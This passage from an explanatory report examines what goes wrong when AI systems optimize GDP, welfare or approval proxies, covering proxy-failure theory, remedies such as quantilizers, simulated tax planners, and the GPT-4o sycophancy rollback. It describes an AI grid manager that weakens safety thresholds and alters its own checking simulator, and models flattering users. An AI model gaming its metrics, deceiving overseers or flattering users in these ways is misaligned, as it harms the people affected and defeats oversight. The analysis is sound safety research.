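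Neth replaces it with a condition called Actual Balance. This requires that at least one omitted attribute is now above its minimum, and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Given Theorem 1, an optimizer that settles will then leave people worse off than they are now. A country at (5, 5, 5, 5) meets the condition, because without leisure it could reach at most 17.3, and it now has 20. The country at (1, 1, 7, 7) does not, because it could give up leisure alone and go from 16 to 17.3. Maximizing A + B still harms that country, since it loses unpaid care as well, so harm can occur even when Actual Balance fails.

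Neth also distinguishes two kinds of loss. In the worked example, fully optimizing the proxy leaves the country 1.9 points below where it started and 5.9 points below the best it could have done. Measuring care and leisure and then maximizing true value would be worthwhile if the effort used up less than 5.9 points of value. Neth argues this way against policies devoted only to GDP, but nobody knows the real figures.

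The model fits GDP well for time, because an hour of leisure or unpaid care is an hour without paid work. It fits less well for health. The model assumes that reducing any attribute saves resources, but sick workers produce less, so a system maximizing GDP would keep them well enough to work. It would not need to keep retired people healthy for this purpose, although selling them treatment would raise GDP. If AI systems took over most work, production would depend less on everyone else's health too.

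Real countries also waste resources, so a government can often improve several things at once, for example by cleaning up the water supply. This may partly explain why income and welfare have so often grown together. Theorem 1 describes only the end of the search and does not specify when that end is reached.

### Proxies that count everything

The proxies in this model ignore some attributes completely. Neth lists this as a limitation, because a proxy could instead cover everything people value but give it the wrong weights. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) found in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that such proxies can also fail badly.

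Their "tradeoff proxies" rise with every attribute that people value and can be wrong only about how much of one attribute makes up for the loss of another. The Pareto frontier is the set of states in which nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another. When the possible states are bounded, some tradeoff proxy leads a full optimizer to a state with a true value of η or less if and only if some point on the frontier has a true value of η or less.

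In the worked example, (10, 0, 0, 0) is on the frontier, because any schooling, care or leisure would have to come out of income. Some proxy that counts all four attributes would therefore select this point. Its value is only 10, so the country would be worse off than under the proxy that ignored two of the attributes.

If the government gave income and schooling twice the weight of care and leisure, full optimization would still reach a true value of 19.0, close to the best possible 20. The weights would have to differ sevenfold before it left the country no better off than at the start. This tolerance comes from the curved resource limit, under which each further unit of an attribute takes more resources than the last. Suppose instead that the limit is straight, so that two goods a and b can total at most 10, and that people value them at 2a + b while the proxy is a + 2b. The optimizer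 then puts everything into b and achieves a true value of 10, when 20 was possible.

Published indices contain large differences in trade-offs. By Martin Ravallion's figures, the 2010 Human Development Index (HDI) valued a year of life, relative to income, about 37 times more highly in the richest countries than in Zimbabwe. The HDI is still not fully a tradeoff proxy, since it doesn't count leisure or income above $75,000. Average life satisfaction comes closer, if people consider everything they value before they answer.

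Cross and colleagues also show that testing can fail to rule out a catastrophic proxy. In one example, an AI system controls two railway switches, which have four possible settings. It rates three settings exactly as people do, but gives the highest rating to the fourth, which makes two trains crash. Cross and colleagues prove that when states vary continuously, any test that allows even a little disagreement with people's ratings will accept some catastrophic proxy. They construct one by taking people's true ratings and sharply raising them in a small region around the worst state, so that the proxy is accurate almost everywhere but ranks that state first.

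An index could therefore match welfare in every country on record and still give its highest score to something disastrous that no country has tried. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only that such proxies exist, not that training or careful design is likely to produce one. Nobody would knowingly choose such an index. The result is more worrying for proxies that a machine learns from data, because their designers may be unable to check them for such errors.

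### Four ways the link can break

These models have perfect data and a single optimizer, whereas real statistics contain errors and are figures that other people respond to. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways that optimizing a proxy can break its link with the goal, and each can affect a social statistic.

- Regressional: choosing the highest score also selects for error. Suppose districts' true average life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and a survey of about 45 people in each district adds an error of the same size. A district that scores 0.9 above the national average is then, on average, only 0.45 above it. A larger survey reduces the problem, but no inexact measure avoids it.
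- Causal: an action changes the statistic without changing what it was evidence of. A government that gave every child growth hormone would raise average height, which historians use as a measure of health, without feeding anyone better.
- Extremal: the optimizer leaves the range in which people observed the link. A fall in unemployment from 10% to 5% usually means that people are better off. A rate of zero would mean that nobody could leave a bad job to look for a better one.
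- Adversarial: other people exploit the measure for their own purposes. If a system pays employers for every job they add, an employer can split one full-time job into two part-time ones and collect the money.

According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), these failures tend to appear in the order given here as optimization gets stronger. Adversarial failures are especially hard to detect in a trial, because people who intend to exploit a measure have a reason to wait until the trial is over. A successful trial of a weak system is therefore little evidence about the failures a stronger one would cause.

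### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

Mancur Olson did not count the number of doctors as a social indicator, because doctors are a means to health. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even slightly confusing means with ends can make an optimizer do as badly as possible.

Their example has three states, which could describe a job program that is waiting for a suitable opening, training someone for it, or placing that person in a job. Waiting is worth 0 per day, training −1 because it costs money, and a placement 100. Openings are rare, so each day of waiting has a 1% chance of leading to training. Training can lead to a placement the next day, but the program can also prolong it indefinitely. After a placement, the program goes back to waiting.

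A program that always moves on spends an average of 100 days waiting, one day training and one day making a placement. It earns 99 points in 102 days, or 0.97 a day. Suppose officials, knowing that training leads to jobs, reward each day of training with 1 point. Moving on then earns 101 points in 102 days, slightly less than 1 a day. Training the same person forever earns exactly 1 a day, so an optimizer chooses that and nobody gets a job. The true result is −1 a day, the worst possible, even though the reward for training was only a hundredth of the reward for a placement.

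Marklund and colleagues prove that an even smaller reward for the means has the same effect if the final goal is valuable enough and hard enough to reach again. Their theorem covers only this three-state example, but they expect similar failures wherever the goal can't be reached often and a low-value step toward it can be repeated easily. They describe a hypothetical AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who get better by resisting their compulsions for longer and longer periods and then leave. A therapist rewarded for each short success could keep asking patients for short ones.

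A system can also make this mistake when it infers goals from people's choices. If officials choose training because it leads to jobs, a common inference method would count training itself as one of their goals. In a video game where players climb a ladder on the way to a key, an agent trained in this way stayed on the top rung.

School enrollment is a risky target because a pupil can stay enrolled without learning. GDP also mixes means and ends. It counts a dollar of investment the same as a dollar of consumption, even though people build most machines for what those machines will produce later. A system maximizing GDP could keep building machines to make more machines. However, the theorem doesn't show that this would happen, because consumption isn't hard to reach in the way that jobs are in the example.

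### Changing the proxy before it fails

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose replacing the proxy as the world changes. Their method relies on each attribute's sensitivity, which is the true value gained per unit of resources spent on it:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂s(i)) / (∂c/∂s(i))

In the worked example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its level. At the start, sensitivity is 0.5 for income and schooling and 0.07 for care and leisure, so A + B is the right proxy. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are 0.1, and the government should stop. Under Theorem 3, a proxy made of the most sensitive attributes is guaranteed to raise true value, at least for small enough changes.

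The guarantee assumes the optimizer wastes nothing, so whatever it takes from care and leisure goes into income and schooling. If it could be wasteful, it might destroy a great deal of leisure for a tiny gain in income, and the only safe instruction would be to switch it off immediately.

The optimizer must also move slowly compared with the reviews. If it raised the proxy from 2 to 14 between two reviews, officials would find a true value of 16 both times and might conclude that the optimizer had done no harm. They would have missed the peak at 20, and the true value would now be close to the steepest part of its decline. National accountants took seventeen years to replace their 2008 rules, which is far too long between reviews of a system that changes its plans every day.

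Neth points out that this remedy requires officials to measure every attribute, including the ones the proxy omits, and to know how much each adds to true value. People use proxies because they can't do this. Neth suggests the less demanding rule of stopping optimization when things start to get worse. Officials would then need to know only whether true value is rising or falling, and whether the system is the cause. Even that can be difficult. If a policy encouraged people to smoke, many of the resulting deaths would come decades later.

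### Penalizing large changes

Another remedy is to stop the optimizer from affecting the attributes its proxy omits. If those attributes do not change, and the proxy weighs the included ones correctly, every gain in the proxy is a gain in true value.

In the worked example, this rule would also prevent any improvement, because care and leisure would stay at 7 and leave no resources for more income or schooling. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore combine the rule with regular changes of proxy. The government first tells the system to maximize income plus leisure while holding schooling and care constant, which takes the country to (5, 1, 7, 5) and a true value of 18. It then tells the system to maximize schooling plus care while holding the other two constant, which raises true value to 20. At each step the system trades some of an attribute with low sensitivity for more of one with high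 sensitivity, and officials again have to measure all four.

Designers who can't list everything that matters can penalize large changes in general. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two existing penalties. Relative reachability penalizes actions that make desirable states harder to reach, which encourages the system to keep its actions reversible. Attainable utility preservation gives the system a set of other goals and penalizes actions that greatly change how well it could achieve them. An action that affects many unrelated goals probably also affects what people really want.

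A system told to raise GDP might have literacy, clean air and road safety as its other goals. A plan to log a whole forest would be penalized because it would greatly reduce how clean the system could make the air. Nobody would have to decide how much clean air is worth, but the system would need a model good enough to predict how each plan affects what it could achieve later. The penalty might also not cover damage to leisure if none of the other goals depended on leisure. Because the penalty applies to large changes of any kind, it could discourage good ones, such as eradicating malaria.

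### Searching less hard

The last remedy keeps the proxy but limits how hard the system optimizes it. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a system called a quantilizer. It starts with a range of actions that people trust, such as the budgets that experienced officials might propose, ranks them by the proxy, and picks one at random from the top few percent.

According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), choosing at random from the top 10% of trusted actions, as ranked by the proxy, has at most ten times the expected harm of choosing at random from all of them. For the top 1%, the limit is a hundred times. Suppose one in every 1,000 budgets that officials might propose would do grave harm that the proxy doesn't measure. A system that picks at random from the top 10% has at most a 1 in 100 chance of choosing a harmful budget, while a maximizer might be certain to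 choose one. This limit is useful for social policy because it holds even if nobody can measure the harm or knows what it would be.

Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that the guarantee works best when unmeasured effects can be harmful but not beneficial. Suppose half of the officials' budgets have unmeasured benefits worth 100 and the other half have unmeasured harms of the same size. These effects average to zero, but if the harmful budgets all score higher on GDP, a quantilizer that picks from the top half will always choose a harmful one. Unmeasured benefits are common in social policy, because ordinary budgets support unpaid care and leisure that GDP omits. Designers would have to know how large those benefits could be, and the guarantee weakens as they get larger.

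Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, including a pinball game and a one-legged robot that had to hop forward. On all three, the quantilizers did better than systems trained to maximize a flawed score. Compared with systems that imitated people, they did clearly better on the hopping task and somewhat worse on the other two.

Those experiments used between 380 and 3,835 human attempts at each task. A ministry with 50 years of annual budgets has too few to choose from the top 1%, so the system's designers would need a model of what officials might plausibly propose, and that model could contain errors. MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly when they make repeated choices. A system that took a 1 in 100 risk of grave harm every working day would have about a 92% chance of causing it within 250 days, compared with 22% for officials who took a 1 in 1,000 risk each day.

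Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects limits on the amount of optimization because they restrict a system's useful planning along with its harmful planning. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, agree that the limits sacrifice potential benefits, but argue that a sufficiently capable system with a fixed goal defined by outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe. In one of their examples, a system that manages a power grid has to reduce the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system relaxes the safety thresholds and alters the simulator that would have revealed the danger. Recorded outages fall while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. A system that acted at random would be much less dangerous, because it would lack the skill to get such changes accepted.

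There is a proof that a safe goal would have to contain an enormous amount of information about what people want, but it assumes that judging one kind of outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. This assumption overstates the problem, because someone who knows that a blackout is bad for one city can reasonably infer that it would be bad for another.

Their other main result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. Under mild conditions, even a goal containing very little information can produce better results than no optimization, if the system stays close enough to a safe starting policy. The theorem shows that a suitable goal and amount of optimization exist, but gives no method for finding them. In the worked example, optimization should stop at a proxy value of 10, but officials who could see only income and schooling would have no way to know that.

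## AI systems that have been given social aggregates to maximize

Since 2020, researchers have built AI systems that set taxes or pensions to raise an aggregate such as GDP, but the ones described here ran only in simulated economies. The systems that reached real people had narrower targets, such as the number of comments on a social network or the share of answers that users liked, and nobody ran them as experiments. The simulations give exact results but leave out most of life.

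### One tax planner with two objectives

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) at the software company Salesforce trained an AI planner to set income taxes in a small simulated world. The inhabitants, who are also AI agents, gather and trade wood and stone, and build houses for coins. Some earn more per house than others. The planner and the inhabitants learn by reinforcement learning, which means trying many actions and repeating those that raise a score. Each inhabitant tries to gain coins without doing too much work. The planner chooses a tax rate for each income bracket and divides the revenue equally among the inhabitants.

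A later version of the work, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), trained the planner on either of two objectives. The first is equality times productivity:

score = [1 − N/(N − 1) × Gini] × total coins

N is the number of inhabitants. This is the Gini correction again, rescaled so that the score is 0 when one inhabitant has every coin. With four inhabitants, multiplying out the formula gives

score = 2 × C₁ + 4/3 × C₂ + 2/3 × C₃ + 0 × C₄

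where C₁ is what the poorest has and C₄ what the richest has. An extra coin for the richest adds nothing, because the loss of equality exactly cancels the gain in the total. The formula also ignores work, so the planner would gain from any tax that got the other three to work much longer for a few more coins.

The second objective is a weighted average of the inhabitants' utilities. Utility rises with coins, though each extra coin adds less than the last, and falls with labor. The weights are inversely proportional to income, so an inhabitant with 10 coins gets ten times the weight of one with 100.

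The planner's taxes did better than the best-known formula for optimal income tax, by the economist Emmanuel Saez. With four inhabitants, they scored about 12% higher on equality times productivity and 8% higher on weighted utility. With ten, the advantages were 8.6% and 2%. The ranking of the older tax systems also depended on the objective. Saez's taxes always beat a simplified version of the American federal income tax on weighted utility, but the American tax often won on equality times productivity, especially with ten inhabitants.

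The simulation showed some effects that Saez's formula misses because it assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else. When the rate on the second-highest bracket rose, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone from the two least skilled inhabitants, so their incomes fell even though they never earned enough to pay that rate. Some inhabitants also learned to avoid tax by shifting income between years so that more of it was taxed at low rates. They did this under the AI's taxes but not under the American ones, whose rates rise steadily with income. The AI's rates were highest in the middle of the income range. Zheng and colleagues could give no intuitive explanation for its schedules, so a parliament would find them hard to debate.

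Unlike any real statistic, weighted utility includes everything the inhabitants of this world care about, because the designers wrote the inhabitants' utility function. The planner has no unmeasured goods, such as clean water or child care, to sacrifice, so the experiment can't show what happens to unmeasured welfare. The 2021 paper warns that its conclusions are not meant for any real economy.

The 2020 paper included one test with real people, who played a version of the game online for money. In the simulation, the AI planner's taxes had improved the balance of equality and productivity, which was its target, by 16% over Saez's. When people replaced the agents it had trained with, its taxes only roughly matched Saez's on that measure, although they did better on weighted utility.

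### Workers with biographies

Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, used language models as both the workers and the planner. Each of up to 100 workers is a model with a short biography that fits US census data. One biography describes a 32-year-old who runs a small technology company and sees higher taxes as a punishment for success. The planner is another model, which is given the best tax rates so far and instructed to try others before settling on the ones with the highest score. Karten and colleagues report that the resulting taxes raised welfare compared with Saez's formula, and that letting the workers vote on whether to keep the planner raised it further.

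The planner's score adds up each worker's utility divided by that worker's income before tax:

welfare = Σ u/z

Dividing utility by income gives more weight to the poor, but it can also reward a planner for making people worse off. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 and has a utility of 100, which contributes 0.0020 to the total. If a new tax leads the worker to cut back and earn $25,000, and utility falls to 90, the contribution rises by 80%, to 0.0036. A planner that searched hard enough could exploit this by discouraging work.

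In one version of the simulation, each worker model also predicts whether the worker would be satisfied with the taxes, and dissatisfaction lowers utility. The score therefore depends partly on a language model's predictions of what an entrepreneur or a teacher would think. These predictions are a convenient way to give simulated people opinions, but they are not evidence of what real entrepreneurs or teachers want.

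The planner also needed to wait for the simulated workers to react. It reached 62% of the best attainable welfare when it changed taxes every 8 steps, and 90% when it waited 128 steps. The runs with longer waits also lasted longer, which may account for some of the difference. The workers finished adjusting within about 120 steps, but real people who respond to a tax by retraining or moving house can take years.

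### GDP, welfare and pension savings as targets

The most recent of these planners tests policies on a model of the American economy. In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) fitted the spending and work of simulated households to government survey data, then adjusted the rest of the model to match national statistics. A language model, a version of DeepSeek, proposes tax or pension policies, tests each one in the simulated economy, and picks the one with the best predicted result. For comparison, the same language model also chose policies without running simulations.

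In the simulated epidemic of 2020, hours of work fell to 88% of what households had planned, and productivity fell too. Planning with the model raised simulated GDP in 2025 by 10.29% compared with direct decisions. The table gives the results for each target.

| Target and policy tool | What the planner chose | Target | Hours worked | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, through taxes, with the epidemic | Lower and less progressive income tax | +10.3% | +15.3% | +10.3% |
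| GDP, through taxes, no epidemic | Lower and less progressive income tax | +8.9% | +13.3% | +8.9% |
| GDP, through pensions, no epidemic | Later retirement, mostly lower contributions | +2.1% | +3.1% | +2.1% |
| Social welfare, through taxes | Higher and more progressive income tax | +34.4% | −12.4% | −11.1% |
| Pension fund, through pensions | Contributions of 17.5% of pay instead of 9.4% | +87.1% | −3.4% | −2.5% |

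Whenever GDP was the target, hours worked rose by more than GDP did. In the epidemic case, output per hour fell by about 4%. For someone working a 40-hour week, a 15.3% rise in hours means more than six extra hours. People also consumed more in return for the extra work, but the target did not count the leisure they lost.

When the target was welfare, which in this kind of model rises with consumption and falls with work, the planner moved taxes in the opposite direction. The welfare gain of 34.4% is not comparable to the percentage loss of GDP, which was about a third of that figure, because utility has no natural unit. Another utility formula that ranked every outcome in the same order could have produced a gain of 5% or 200%.

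Mi and colleagues use the size of the pension fund as a proxy for whether the pension system is sustainable. For a worker earning $50,000, the higher rate would raise contributions from $4,700 to $8,750 a year. The increase may be worth paying if the fund would otherwise run out. But the target gives the planner no reason to stop growing the fund once it is large enough, and it leaves out what workers give up and how much pensioners receive.

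These results show that a language model with a simulator can find policies that raise whichever number it is given as a target, and that changing the target can reverse the policy. They are much weaker evidence of what the policies would do in the United States. The planner chose its policies using the same simulator that scored the final results, an advantage the direct decision-maker did not have.

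The GDP gain depends on people working more when taxes fall, but the simulator was least accurate at predicting changes in individual working hours. Its error was 0.94 on a scale where predicting the same average change for everyone would give 1. It also predicted no work for only 7% of people in the test data, when 24% had reported none. The simulator forecast total output, consumption and capital for 2024 to within 0.8%, but that was only one year ahead and under familiar policies. When run from 2014 without new data, it missed the fall in output in 2020.

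Testing the chosen policy in a second simulator, built by other people on different assumptions, would catch some of the errors in the first simulator that helped the policy rank first, but it would miss anything that both simulators left out.

### What a revenue total would conceal

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) places 100 language-model agents in a simulation of the lakeside district of Pokhara, a tourist town in Nepal. The agents work shifts and buy food, and some own one or more of the 762 businesses and can set prices and wages. Nobody told the agents to maximize revenue or any other total, and the experiment had no criterion of success. It is therefore evidence about how such an economy behaves when demand rises, not about what an optimizer does.

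The researchers varied the number of tourists and tracked every rupee.

| | Few tourists (0.5 an hour) | Many tourists (6 an hour) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue, rupees | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses with any sales | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Wages, rupees | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Wages as a share of revenue | 90% | 20% | |

Revenue rose by more than a million rupees. Wages rose by about 7,000 rupees, an increase that could be due to chance, and owners kept nearly all of the rest. An official who followed only total revenue would have reported a boom, and an AI system rewarded for total revenue would have received the same reward whether or not the money reached workers.

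The town is not a reliable forecast of how AI would run a real one. Owners rarely changed prices, though they could, and Regmi and colleagues did not test whether reminding owners that they could raise wages would have made a difference. The agents also spent only 3% to 4% of a 5,000-rupee gift, while human households typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall. Switching to another language model changed every outcome the researchers compared, and median wealth fell by 23%.

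The length of the run also affected the results. After two simulated weeks, the correlation between the agents' starting and final wealth rankings was 0.96. In the one run that lasted 26 weeks, it fell to 0.75. Stopping the evaluation after two weeks would have shown little change in the agents' relative wealth.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's early algorithm for ranking posts optimized clicks, likes, comments and the total time people spent on the site, according to *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*. In January 2018 the company switched to what it called "meaningful social interactions", a weighted count that favored comments and exchanges between friends. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as a matter of welfare. *A framework for designing AI systems that support community wellbeing* quotes him as wanting services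 that were "good for people's wellbeing" as well as fun.

Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that people benefit more from talking with those they care about than from passively watching videos. But software can't easily measure whether a conversation benefits people, so the company counted comments, reactions and shares. Comments counted whether they were insults or congratulations, and quarrels produce more of them than birthday greetings do.

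In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published the Facebook Files, a series of articles about the company's internal documents. It reported that Facebook's researchers had found that publishers and political parties were making their posts angrier because anger drew comments, which the new ranking rewarded. Facebook responded that a change in ranking was not the source of the world's divisions.

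Facebook had a point. Politics was getting angrier for other reasons too, and there was no comparable platform still using the old ranking, so the documents can't show how much anger the metric added. They are better evidence that people who make a living from attention study a ranking rule and adapt to it. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* concludes that engineers had little control over the outcome, because users copy whatever the algorithm rewards and the algorithm then responds to what they post.

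### Training on user approval

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter people and agree with almost anything they wrote. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

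Before OpenAI released the update, some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. The company released it because a small group of users had liked it in a trial. A trial that measured approval could not have revealed this problem, because people approve of flattery.

OpenAI made several changes at once, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. It does show that an approval signal helped produce a result its designers did not want, in a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Users rated each answer moments after receiving it, and nobody knew whether a person who liked an answer about leaving a job or a marriage was still glad of it a month later.

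*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites other evidence that what users approve of can differ from what benefits them. In one study, people readily followed personal advice from AI, but their well-being did not improve. In another, flattering models made users more dependent on the system. The same study found that these models also left people less willing to repair a relationship after a conflict, according to *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026). Less flattery can also displease users. Anderson and colleagues note that people complained when the model became colder.

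### Proposals to use well-being instead

Well-being seems the obvious alternative to approval as a target, and researchers proposed using it years before the GPT-4o update. *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) suggests that companies could manage the harm their optimizing systems do to communities by monitoring established measures of well-being. In the same year, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body that writes technical standards, issued IEEE 7010, a procedure for assessing how an AI system affects people's lives.

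*IEEE 7010* (Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues, 2020), a paper by people who helped write the standard of that name, describes the steps in applying it. An organization first works out whom its system might affect and consults them. For a product used in schools, that would include pupils, parents and teachers. It then chooses indicators from twelve areas of life, such as health, work and community, and puts them on a dashboard. It measures these indicators before the system is in use and again afterwards to see what has changed.

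Using the indicators to check the system, rather than having the system maximize them, avoids much of the danger. But IEEE 7010 is a recommended practice, so organizations are not required to follow it. A company that found its product was making people lonelier could also follow every step and still leave the product unchanged, unless it had decided in advance what result would make it act.

Anderson and colleagues go further and propose making well-being a training target. They want companies to offer at least one opt-in mode designed to promote long-term well-being. Users could choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them, and they could always overrule it.

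One of their examples is a person who keeps asking an AI whether someone they like is losing interest. Each time, the AI reassures them that the other person is probably busy. No single reply is wrong, but weeks of them can keep someone from facing the truth. To train a model to avoid this, a company would need a signal that covers more than one reply. The cheapest option is to reward features of a reply that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone consider another person's point of view. A more expensive one is to train a second model to predict from part of a conversation how it will turn out. The most expensive is to ask people days or weeks later whether they regret what they did, and reward the conversations that led to less regret.

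### Objections to well-being as a training target

The most practical difficulty is that well-being changes slowly while AI systems go through rapid cycles of optimization, a mismatch that van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024) point out in *Positive AI*. If a company updates its model every month and one of the model's behaviors takes a year to do damage, the evidence will concern a version the company has already replaced. Denton and colleagues add that it is hard to attribute a change in someone's life to a particular behavior of a model, because so much else affects that person's life. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose productivity rose when they started using AI but whose own expertise gradually declined, which a survey after the first month would have missed.

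Measuring over a longer period may not be enough. Companies that recommend videos or posts learned long ago that clicks are a poor guide to what users want, and many switched to "long-term value". They mostly measured this by whether people kept coming back, according to Denton and colleagues, but people who are addicted to a service also keep coming back.

Follow-up surveys would raise privacy problems, and Anderson and colleagues accept that the surveys should be voluntary and collect as little as possible. The answers would then come only from people who chose the mode and also chose to reply. These people may already be doing better than others, so a company would have to randomly assign some volunteers to the ordinary mode to learn whether the new one helps. As with life satisfaction, an assistant rewarded for low regret could raise its score by persuading people that their bad decisions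 were good.

Another objection is that an AI trained to improve people's lives would impose someone else's idea of a good life. Anderson and colleagues answer that users would choose the mode, see the assistant's reasons when it disagreed, and be free to ignore it, though they concede that defaults and labels can still steer people. This is a good answer when an adult asks about their own exercise plan, but the user's choice doesn't protect other people affected by the advice, such as an employee whose manager asks whether to dismiss them.

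Some critics would change only the product and not the training, for example by adding a reminder to take a break. Anderson and colleagues reply that the model would still tend to give responses that win approval, and that a company under commercial pressure might gradually remove the reminders. The GPT-4o episode partly supports their reply, since it began with a change in training and ended when OpenAI restored an earlier version of the model.

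Choice protects people much less when the system is public, because nobody can opt out of the economy. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* warns that metrics can create an illusion of objectivity and so take political decisions away from democratic processes. It recommends involving the people affected in building the metric, for instance by showing them pairs of posts and asking which should rank higher. Citizens could compare tax policies in the same way if they saw the likely effects of each, including effects the target leaves out. In the Economic World Model, that would mean telling them that the policy with 10% more output also required about 15% more work.

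## What the reform of indicators offers to the designers of AI targets

Economists and statisticians have spent decades trying to show decision-makers what GDP leaves out. They have been more successful at producing new indicators than at getting governments to use them. Several of their reforms could also serve as rules for choosing an AI system's target. But only governments have tried these reforms, and a government can ignore an indicator it dislikes, whereas an AI system that optimizes an indicator always acts on it.

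### Commissions, budgets and laws

In 2008 President Nicolas Sarkozy of France set up a commission on measuring progress, led by the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi. Its 2009 report, as quoted by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, called for a shift "from measuring economic production to measuring people's well-being". The commission wanted governments to pay more attention to household income, how it is distributed, and how people rate their own lives.

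It also recommended reporting present well-being separately from sustainability, because people can live well for a while by using up what later generations will need. It compared a combined figure to a car gauge that adds the speed to the fuel left in the tank. The gauge would show 70 both for a car doing 60 miles an hour with 10 gallons left and for a car doing 10 miles an hour with 60 gallons left, so neither driver would know when to refuel.

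Many governments now publish a dashboard, a set of indicators shown side by side without a total. Corlet Walker and Jackson's *Measuring Prosperity* cites a 2018 review which found that dashboards tend to last, but that there is little evidence they affect policy. Bizikova, Wagner and Adhikari, who work on these reforms for two Canadian research organizations, find that statistical offices can assemble the data for many indicators, but that getting ministries to use them in budgets and investment decisions is harder.

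New Zealand tried to solve this by changing its budget process. In 2019 its ministers had to show how their spending requests would serve five well-being priorities, and the largest result was NZ$1.9 billion for mental health. But a national inquiry had called for a big expansion of mental health services six months earlier, so the government might have spent much of the money anyway. The UN expert group lists New Zealand among the countries that have successfully built well-being into budgeting, but it gives no example of a decision that changed as a result. The government that took office in 2023 dropped the "wellbeing budget" label.

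Wales passed the Well-being of Future Generations Act in 2015. The act sets seven goals, requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions, and created a commissioner who can advise those bodies but not overrule them. In 2019 the first minister rejected a motorway around Newport that a planning inspector had recommended and the commissioner had opposed. The first minister cited both cost and environmental damage, so the act may have contributed to the decision, but it is impossible to say how much.

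### The United Nations dashboard of 2026

The UN group's report, *Counting What Counts*, proposes 31 indicators in four components. Nearly half come from the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030, so many countries already collect the data.

| Component | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Foundational principles (5) | Deaths in conflicts; people who report discrimination or harassment; women and girls who have suffered violence from a partner; greenhouse gas emissions; biodiversity |
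| Current well-being (14) | Household disposable income; labor underutilization; time spent on unpaid domestic and care work; healthy life expectancy; low-birthweight babies; basic proficiency in reading and mathematics; computer skills; homicides; feeling safe walking alone after dark; life satisfaction; loneliness; satisfaction with public services; fine particles in city air; safe drinking water |
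| Equity and inclusion (6) | Wealth share of the richest 1%; Gini index; poverty headcount ratio; women's hourly earnings compared with men's; rural people living within 2 km of an all-season road; multidimensional poverty |
| Sustainability and resilience (6) | Produced capital; young people not in work, education or training; years of life lost to early death; trust in other people; confidence in the civil service; environmental assets |

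The group limited the list to outcomes and left out what it calls enablers, such as research and technological capacity. It did not fully succeed, since the list still includes rural roads and produced capital, which are means to other things.

The group chose not to count torture, forced disappearances, extrajudicial killings and crimes against humanity, which it writes "cannot be meaningfully reduced to metrics". It adds that the indicators need legal commitments and strong institutions alongside them. If a government tortured fewer people this year than last, the statistic would improve, but few people would call its record acceptable.

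The group's 14 members could not agree on a headline index and described two possibilities. One adjusts household disposable income per person for inequality, upward if inequality is below a reference level and downward if it is above. If the adjustment used the Gini coefficient in the simplest way, with a reference level of 0.40, a country with an income of $20,000 per person and a Gini of 0.45 would score $20,000 × 0.55/0.60, or about $18,300.

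The other possibility also reduces the score when a country falls below a benchmark, such as the median country's level, in health, environmental quality or another area. If the index penalized only shortfalls, a country with a life expectancy of 80 and a benchmark of 74 could lose six years of it without changing its score. That would hardly matter in a published ranking, but an optimizer working for that country could trade those years for income.

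Governments have not settled the question either. According to a United Nations transcript of the launch in May 2026, the group's co-chair, Nora Lustig, said that dashboards alone can't show whether well-being is improving overall when their indicators move in different directions. She wanted a single number to publish beside GDP. A call for contributions over the summer drew more than 160 replies (United Nations, 2026). According to the resulting paper of September 4, some contributors want no headline number, others want a few and others want one composite index. Spain and Malaysia restarted the talks in November and are leading them toward a General Assembly resolution.

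Mexico has already matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its own statistics, and Britain tracks 59 well-being indicators of its own. But GDP remains influential. The Point's *UN takes a step towards ending GDP era* notes that about a week after the report appeared, Australia's treasurer still presented GDP growth as the sign of a healthy economy in the annual budget speech.

### Lessons from earlier failures

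Cobb and Rixford drew twelve lessons from earlier indicator projects, one of which is that long lists lose force. Oregon began its benchmarks program with 158 indicators, let the number grow to 272, and then cut it to 92 to make the list more useful. Cobb and Rixford doubt that a project with more than two or three categories of indicator will move people to ask deeper questions.

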